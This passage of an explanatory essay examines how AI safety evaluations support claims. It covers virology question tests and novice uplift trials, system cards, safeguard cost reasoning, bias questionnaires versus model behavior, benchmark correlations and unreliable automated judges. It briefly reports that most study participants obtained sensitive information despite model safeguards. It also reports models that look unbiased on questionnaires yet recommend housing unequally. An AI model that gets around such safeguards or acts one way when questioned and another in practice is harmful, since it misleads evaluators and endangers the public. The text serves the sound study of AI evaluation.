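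The constructed study would be an inexpensive way to test whether the method carries over. Before seeing any results, the group could have someone rate the demands of all 400 requests and use the model's profile to predict which drafts will be defective. With ordinary search results, 90 drafts are defective, which is enough for a useful check of the predictions. The group should compare predictions with results within each request type as well as across both. Otherwise, a method that could only tell the two types apart would look better than it is.

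If the predictions proved accurate, the group could use them to decide which new types of request to try first and where to focus its testing. It would still need to study its reviewers, because in the constructed results the two types of request differ by only 7 percentage points before review, and almost all of the later gap comes from differences in what the lawyers caught.

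## From biology question tests to laboratory work

The employment-law group could settle its question by counting defects in finished memos. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon can't run the equivalent test, so it has to rely on other evidence. The usual argument is that the model answers expert biology questions well, so it would help a novice do laboratory work, and it therefore raises the risk of serious harm. Researchers call the improvement people get from using a model "uplift".

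| Field | Question test | Laboratory trial | Claim about serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A model alone | A novice using a model | Someone who wants to cause harm, using a model |
| Population | Questions written by experts | Set tasks for volunteers | Attempts by people with a motive |
| Conditions | The question contains the details | Equipped laboratory, materials in stock | The person has to find both |
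| Outcome | Correct answer | Task completed | People harmed |
| Period | The model on the test date | The models of that summer | Whatever models are available then |

Every field changes at both joins. The first join combines two changes, since a novice has to think of the questions and carry out the answers. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, as Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, but following them takes skills that biologists learn through practice and mentoring. At the second join, the number of people who want to cause harm also matters. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that people with the motive seldom have the expertise and resources. A trial with volunteers can't measure how often a model would bring motive, expertise and resources together.

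### What a high score shows

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio introduced in 2025, consists of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The latest models scored 55% to 61%. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that one earlier model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

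Scores also depend on which part of the test a developer uses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full test and leaves out the 172 that require images. It warns that the result does not apply to the whole test, and that the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

Reynolds explains the gap between such a score and a broader claim with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but an emerald first examined after that date would be green under one and blue under the other. Similarly, a model's correct answers fit both "it can help with laboratory work" and "it can answer experts' written questions about laboratory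 work". More questions of the same kind would not show which is right.

A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer troubleshooting questions probably can't help a novice solve the same problems, so developers used to cite scores below expert level as evidence of low risk. Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% probability to the claim that a new model substantially helps novices at the bench, and expects 98% of models that help and 60% of models that don't to outscore experts. A score above the experts' would raise the probability to 41%, while a lower score would reduce it to 2%. If 95% of the unhelpful models also outscored the experts, a high score would raise the probability only to 31%. The test therefore becomes less useful as models improve, which is why METR considers such tests insufficient on their own.

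### Novices working on a screen

Researchers don't need a laboratory to move from testing a model alone to testing people who use one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and others, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of written or computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

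But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Hindustan Times reports that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models scored unaided. Newer models may explain some of that difference, but a novice can also miss a good answer by asking the wrong question or trusting the wrong reply. A model's score is therefore not a substitute for the score of a person using it, even on the same questions.

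### The randomized trial at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each participant was in.

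The main outcome was completion of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

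Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The trial is still evidence against some claims. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the sequence. Four of the 77 did, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, so the forecast was too high for these people and these models. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect.

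There were signs of a smaller effect. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with models were also more likely to reach the step. These 21 results depend on one another, because the same people attempted all the tasks and had to pass early steps to reach later ones.

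After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. The same model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing the three-task core sequence, compared with the 2.9 that cubing 1.42 would give. Cubing isn't valid here because 1.42 is a prediction for a new task of the same general kind and doesn't describe each of the three core tasks.

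The bench estimate of 1.42 is far below the 4.16 from the on-screen study, but the two are hard to compare. In cell culture, 55.3% of the group without models succeeded, so even a perfect assistant could have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. The studies also used different tasks and measured different outcomes. Together they suggest that models help much less at the bench than on a screen, but they don't measure how much less.

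Participants in the trial worked on the three tasks separately and did not have to combine their results into one continuous project. They also did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. Completing the core sequence is therefore weaker evidence of a complete capability than the name suggests, and Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a successful participant could carry out such a project independently.

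### Whether the result applies to newer models

Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. A claim about models from late 2026 concerns newer models than the trial used, and the trial alone can't show how much that difference matters.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for the cloning task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before doing any physical work. Only 29 of the 77 people with models used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original records had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, because they suggested that 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded. But many of those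 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

The models often gave wrong advice about these choices, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 56 people had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, 23 would have succeeded instead of 12. This holds only if the other 27 were as capable at lab work as the 29 who chose correctly, which is doubtful because the 29 may have been more careful or more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues also say it is impossible to know how the others would have done with the right materials.

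Better advice wouldn't remove the physical obstacle either, since 17 of the 29 failed after choosing correctly. The reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't measure it. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still presented this uplift as something future trials could find.

More realistic tests on a screen can't settle the question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to test molecular cloning plans, but says it does not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results. These tests can reveal bad advice more cheaply than a trial, but they don't show whether a person can carry out good advice.

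### How developers combine the evidence

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading an AI safety evaluation as scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. This is often difficult with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, because the developer combines many kinds of test into one overall judgment.

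Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes written virology tests, uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, in the same section. These tests are closer to converging evidence than to a chain, because their separate results bear on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Even calling them convergent claims too much if one test measures what the model knows and another measures what a person can do with its help.

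The results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, illustrate the difference. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on its card, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, generally matching or slightly exceeding earlier models. But in a virology uplift trial, people using it averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. A developer that looked only at the question test could have missed much of this improvement. The trial appears to have scored written protocols, so it provides direct evidence about planning but not laboratory work.

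Few trials of any kind have been run. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. This design tests people working with a model, but it includes no laboratory work.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 contains a clearer case of composition, in a different area of risk. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross its threshold for automating AI research because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This inference relies on the conclusion about Mythos 5 and on the assumption that a model with lower scores on these tests is less capable in practice. The same kind of assumption failed when the office chose between systems H and L.

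OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 adds tests related to other routes to harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two, both of which OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, which is relevant to whether it could help researchers choose hypotheses. In the other, it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own, which bears on whether it could do work that a novice would otherwise do by hand. Neither test involves a novice, so neither shows whether a model that does well on question tests would help a novice in the laboratory. Using the simulation as a step in a different argument would require evidence that success in it predicts success with real equipment.

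A large enough bench trial of the current model could replace its question score as evidence for a claim about novices, but it could not replace the rest of the argument about harm. METR suggests combining the two kinds of evidence by running trials about twice a year and using them to check the question tests that developers run on every model in between. That would be composition, but it requires trials of several models with different scores. The 2025 trial can't cleanly link even one model's score to uplift, because participants could switch freely between models.

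Reynolds would have a developer state whether each claim is supported and what its limits are. For these models, the evidence supports the claim that they answer expert questions well, and Anthropic's trials support the claim that they help people write better plans. How much they help people in the laboratory and how they affect the risk of an attack are unresolved.

### Acting before the chain is complete

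Developers have made release decisions without these answers. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 stated that, after uplift trials, red-teaming and written tests, the company could not rule out that the model crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards. This precaution doesn't require Anthropic to show that the model gives dangerous uplift.

The case for precaution compares costs. If $p$ is the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift, $B$ is the expected harm that a safeguard would prevent in that case, and $C$ is the cost of the safeguard, then acting is worthwhile when

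$$p \times B > C$$

Suppose using the safeguard loses 1 unit of value but would prevent a loss of 50 units if the model gives dangerous uplift. A developer should adopt it if $p$, the probability of dangerous uplift, is above 2%. At 15%, the developer should clearly adopt it, although the model probably doesn't give dangerous uplift.

METR points out that safeguards take months to build, so a developer that starts only after a trial shows danger will be late. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Sella Nevo of the research organization RAND argues for building preventive measures now, although nobody knows how fast these capabilities will advance.

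A sound decision to add safeguards doesn't establish the uncertain premise behind it. "We could not rule out uplift" describes the developer's evidence, and the statement is easiest to make when that evidence is weak. A developer that had run no trials could say it about almost any capable model. Anyone who cites the safeguards as proof that the model is dangerous is adding a conclusion that the decision did not depend on.

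The distinction between justifying a precaution and proving uplift matters because other measures cost more. Suppose the evidence from a trial lowers $p$ from 30% to 15%. The safeguard that costs 1 is still worthwhile. But if withholding the model altogether costs 10 and would prevent the same 50 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 20%, so it was justified before the trial and no longer is. METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates after the 2025 trial. A developer that treated its earlier precaution as proof of uplift would have no reason to lower its estimate.

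The benefit $B$ also has to be estimated from evidence. In Zhang's study of novices working on a screen, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If a safeguard stopped only a tenth of the harm the developer expected it to stop, the required probability in the example would rise from 2% to 20%. A developer can defend acting without proof of uplift, but it still needs evidence that its safeguards work.

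How long a developer can wait for better evidence depends on whether it can reverse its decision. METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials assumes a company can tighten safeguards on a model it controls if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall them. The same incomplete chain of evidence may therefore justify stronger precautions for an open-weight release.

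## Several tests that agree

A developer that can't complete a chain of evidence may instead point to several tests that agree. This support is sturdier than a chain because each result should still provide some evidence without the others. But its strength depends on why the tests agree, and it may support a different claim from the one the developer needs.

### Three questionnaires and three matched tasks

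In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. They then gave the models everyday tasks in which the same traits might show. Fifteen were open models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, and the other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

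| Trait | Questionnaire | Matched task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 statements | Write reference letters for men and women |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 questions | Recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 30 items | Give advice on moral dilemmas |

To check reliability, the researchers changed the questionnaires in ways that should make little difference. When they reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 144 American participants did. When they ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, most models kept at least 75% of their answers.

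Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19%, little more than the 17% expected from picking at random among six options. On the racism questionnaire, Gemma 3 1B kept every answer when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate, but for the smallest models some scores depend heavily on how the options are laid out.

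Scores on the questionnaires were correlated in the ways psychological theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that gave more weight to authority scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Those that gave more weight to fairness scored lower on hostile sexism, the belief that women try to control men (-0.37).

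With only 17 models, these correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the first runs from about -0.03 to 0.78, and the other two intervals also include zero. All three correlations have the predicted sign, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if the traits were unrelated and the three results independent. Jung and colleagues say the results confirm the expected relationships, which is a stronger claim than data from 17 models can justify.

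### Low scores and biased behavior

The questionnaire scores did not predict behavior. Across the 16 models that could follow the task instructions, the correlation between score and behavior was negative or weakly positive for every trait. It was negative for sexism and racism, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse.

The housing task gives the clearest evidence. Each model answered 200 requests from people moving to large American cities by picking five neighborhoods from a list of 20. Jung and colleagues rated the neighborhoods on an index of income, employment and similar measures, then compared the averages for white and Black users. The gap in favor of white users was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Larger models often had larger gaps. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap rose from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 with model size. Larger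 models also tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire.

Size may explain part of the reversal. A very small model may have learned too little about Chicago's neighborhoods to steer anyone toward or away from them, and it may be worse at recognizing which questionnaire answers people find offensive. A larger model could do better on the questionnaire and worse on the housing task because it has learned more about both. Jung and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that direct questions about women or Black people trigger behavior learned in safety training, while requests for a letter or a neighborhood recommendation do not.

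The evidence on sexism is weaker. The researchers counted stereotyped words in 48 types of letter and calculated a score, where 1 means no difference between letters for men and women. All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, and many were too close together for their order to mean much. One of the word lists also includes "her" and "him". "Her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", so a letter about a woman contains more of the listed words than an otherwise identical letter about a man. This grammatical difference may account for some of the measured sexism.

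Even so, neither task gave evidence that a low questionnaire score is a sign of good conduct. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but, by this measure, wrote the most stereotyped letters of all 16 models.

### What the agreement supports

Reynolds uses this study as an example of convergence. If a sexism test and a racism test were both measuring noise, their scores would be unlikely to correlate as theory predicts. The correlations between the questionnaires are therefore some evidence that each one measures something stable about a model's answers.

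A claim about conduct also depends on the premise that whatever the questionnaires measure affects what a model does when someone asks it for a letter. Psychologists have evidence of such a link in people, including research connecting sexism scores with worse evaluations of female job applicants. Jung and colleagues looked for the link in these models and didn't find it. More agreement between questionnaires wouldn't have been evidence of the link, because the questionnaires record only which answers a model picks, not what it writes in a letter.

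Safety training alone could produce this agreement. Suppose some developers train their models more thoroughly than others to reject offensive statements. Those models would reject both sexist and racist statements, so scores on the two questionnaires would correlate across models even if the training had no effect on letters or housing advice. Low scores on both might doubly reassure a buyer even though they reflect the same training.

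The study covers only one task for each trait, and a different task might have matched the questionnaires better. A better match would support using the scores to predict behavior in that task. An office that wanted a model to write reference letters would still do better to test the letters it writes.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Benchmarks usually agree with each other much more than these questionnaires did. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this pattern as a general factor, a single score that accounts for much of the difference between people. Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023; final version 2024). Larger models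 scored higher on this factor, though each increase in size brought a smaller gain.

The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. In the data, however, subject knowledge merged with reading and writing. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), described its results with three factors, for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The number of abilities the tests seem to measure therefore depends partly on which models and tests researchers include.

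In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether the general factor is stable over time. The analysis uses principal components. The first component is the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It would account for 100% of the variation if all the tests ranked models identically and by the same margins. The four-benchmark version of the analysis covers general knowledge, grade-school math, competition math and coding, and the five-benchmark version adds graduate-level science questions.

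| Models released | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | no figure |

Models that reason at length before answering arrived in the last period. The fall from 92% to 64% rests on only four models, and Krakauer treats it as descriptive. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any relation between the four benchmarks, the first component still reached about 64% in one shuffle out of 20. With four models, chance alone would produce even larger values. The 64% is therefore compatible with a weaker general factor, an unchanged one or none.

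The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, because a general factor is statistically detectable in both periods. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, as developers stopped following the same recipe. Another possible cause is that the benchmarks became too easy. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when scores cluster near the top of a scale, random error accounts for more of the remaining differences between models. This can lower correlations even if the models are as alike as before.

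Release date also creates agreement. Newer models tend to do better at everything, so even benchmarks of unrelated skills would correlate in a sample of old and new models. Across all 19 models with five scores, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, it accounted for 77%. Most of the agreement remained, but a developer who quoted the 90% figure would be counting general progress as evidence that the tests measure one ability.

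A stable general factor would not establish what a high score predicts. As in Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, the same results fit more than one generalization. Reynolds points out that success in law, mathematics and coding could mean that a model is generally capable, or only that it does well on short tasks, in familiar formats, or on material that overlaps with its training data. A profile that predicts success from the demands of each question is more informative than the factor, but its predictions also have to hold on new kinds of task.

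### How many tests a set of tests is worth

When tests share a source of error, adding another test improves the evidence less than the count suggests. Suppose $n$ tests estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

With independent errors, $r$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would give the same precision:

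$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Three tests with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15, independent tests. If each test has a margin of error of 10 points, averaging three independent tests reduces it to 5.8 points, but averaging these three reduces it only to 9.3. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the effective number of tests can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here.

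The correlation in this formula is between the tests' errors. Researchers usually report the correlation between scores, which can be high because the tests measure the same ability. Suppose 80% of the variation in scores on each of three benchmarks comes from the same ability and 20% from independent errors. The scores correlate at 0.8, but the errors don't correlate, so the benchmarks count as three independent tests. If the 80% instead comes from how much of the test material was in each model's training data, the scores still correlate at 0.8, but all of that agreement is shared error, and the benchmarks count as 1.15 independent tests.

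Nobody can tell these two situations apart using only the scores. To distinguish them, an evaluator could replace the questions with ones no model has seen, or compare the scores with performance on real work. The average correlation between benchmarks in Krakauer's data was 0.82. Putting that number into the formula would wrongly treat any real ability the benchmarks share as a fault.

Shared questions are the most obvious source of shared error. If three tests draw on the same textbook, a mistake in the textbook affects all three, and so does a model having memorized it. A shared scorer has a similar effect. In the study by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote Reddit posts as dilemmas about authority and purity, then scored the models' advice on those dilemmas. A mistake in how GPT-4o interpreted respect for authority could affect both the dilemmas and the scores. The researchers reduced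 this risk by filtering the dilemmas by hand and checking 100 of the scores, 88 of which matched human judgment.

Using several scorers doesn't remove the problem if they make the same mistakes. A larger panel isn't necessarily better, since the panel of three language models described earlier did worse than a single GPT-4o-mini judge.

The models tested can also be related. Jung and colleagues' 17 models come from five families, counting Centaur as a Llama model because it was built from one. If results for models in the same family correlated at 0.5 and different families were unrelated, the 17 would be worth about 7 independent models for estimating an average. Ilić and Gignac addressed this problem when they cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing models of the same size with similar names. But models with different names can come from the same base model, so their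 sample is probably still equivalent to far fewer than 591 independent models.

### Whether varied evidence confirms more

These examples seem to support a principle many philosophers of science have accepted: varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of similar evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* that the principle has exceptions.

Their argument concerns sources that may be unreliable. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system meets a standard, and can get two verdicts either from one automated judge or from two separate judges. A reliable judge is always right. An unreliable one ignores the system and passes it at random with probability $a$, making a fresh random choice each time. The probability that any given judge is reliable is $\rho$. If both verdicts are passes, the Bayes factors for the claim that the system meets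 the standard are

$$\text{One judge twice: } 1+\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a^2} \qquad \text{Two judges: } \left(1+\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a}\right)^2$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.1, the factor is 26 when both passes come from one judge and 12.25 when they come from two. If the odds start even, the two passes raise the probability that the system meets the standard to 96% with one judge but only to 92% with two.

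This is because the verdicts are also evidence about the judge. An unreliable judge would pass the system twice only 1% of the time, so after two passes the judge is 93% likely to be reliable. With two judges, each judge's reliability has to be established separately, and each is only 66% likely to be reliable after both have passed the system. One judge is better whenever $(1-a)(1-\rho)$ is greater than one half. With $a$ at 0.1, this is true when a judge has less than a 44% chance of being reliable. At a 60% chance, two judges are better, with a factor of 256 against 151 for one judge.

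This shows that the principle doesn't always hold, but the exception depends on unreliable judges choosing a new verdict at random each time. Automated judges often repeat the same mistake. Suppose an unreliable judge picks one verdict at random and then always gives it, as might happen if a system's fluent style biased it. A second pass from that judge adds nothing, so the factor for one judge asked twice falls to 3.5, while the factor for two judges stays at 12.25. Evaluators who suspect a consistent bias still have good reason to use a different judge. Asking the same judge again is useful mainly for checking whether its verdicts are random.

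Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new test adds useful variety if it can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival explanation of the results so far. He rejects statistical independence as the way to define that variety. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen moving in water in 1827, one explanation was that they were alive. Repeating the observation with pollen from more plants could not have ruled this out, but Brown ruled it out by finding the same motion in powdered minerals.

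Suppose a language model has low scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism, and an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model treats people fairly and that it has only learned to reject offensive statements. A third questionnaire would probably give a low score in either case, so it would leave the odds even. If a fair model has an 80% chance of making equal housing recommendations, and a model that has only learned to reject offensive statements has a 20% chance, observing equal recommendations would raise the odds of fairness to 4 to 1. The housing test is more useful because the two explanations predict different results.

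Schupbach's account is a better guide to choosing tests than counting them, but an evaluator can use it only against rival explanations that someone has thought of. Nobody designs a test to rule out an unsuspected flaw in a scoring program. Using different questions, scorers and research teams can still help with such flaws, because a flaw in one of them is less likely to affect every test.

### When a favorable result lowers confidence

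Engineers who assess safety-critical software often support a safety claim with two separate lines of argument, or "legs", such as a long run of tests without failures and a mathematical check that the program matches its specification. They hope one leg will hold if an assumption behind the other is wrong.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modeled a claim supported by two arguments, or "legs". In one plausible example, the second leg cut the remaining doubt about the claim to a third of its previous level. But they also found cases in which adding an entirely favorable second leg reduced confidence in the claim. Their model was idealized, and they took no position on how often this happens in real assessments.

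A favorable result may also be evidence that an assumption is false. In a hypothetical example, two tests use the same scoring program. An evaluator gives a 50% probability to the claim that a system rarely produces dangerous instructions, and a 10% probability to the scorer being broken, in which case it marks every response safe. The system passes the first test, then gets a perfect score on a second test so hard that even safe systems usually make a mistake.

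| Probability of the result | Scorer works, system safe | Scorer works, system unsafe | Scorer broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the first test | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Perfect score on the second | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

The first result alone raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 83%. The perfect score alone would raise it to 60%. But if the two results are independent once we know whether the system is safe and the scorer works, both together raise it to only 71%.

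The perfect score lowers confidence because it is much more likely if the scorer is broken. The probability of a broken scorer rises from 18% after the first test to 54% after both. If the scorer is broken, neither test provides evidence about the system, so this rise weakens the first result as well as the second.

If the second test used a separate scorer with the same 10% chance of being broken, the two results would raise the probability of safety to 88%. An evaluator who has already used one scorer for both tests can instead check that scorer on responses known to be dangerous. If it flags them and the evaluator becomes certain that it works, the same two results raise the probability to 95%.
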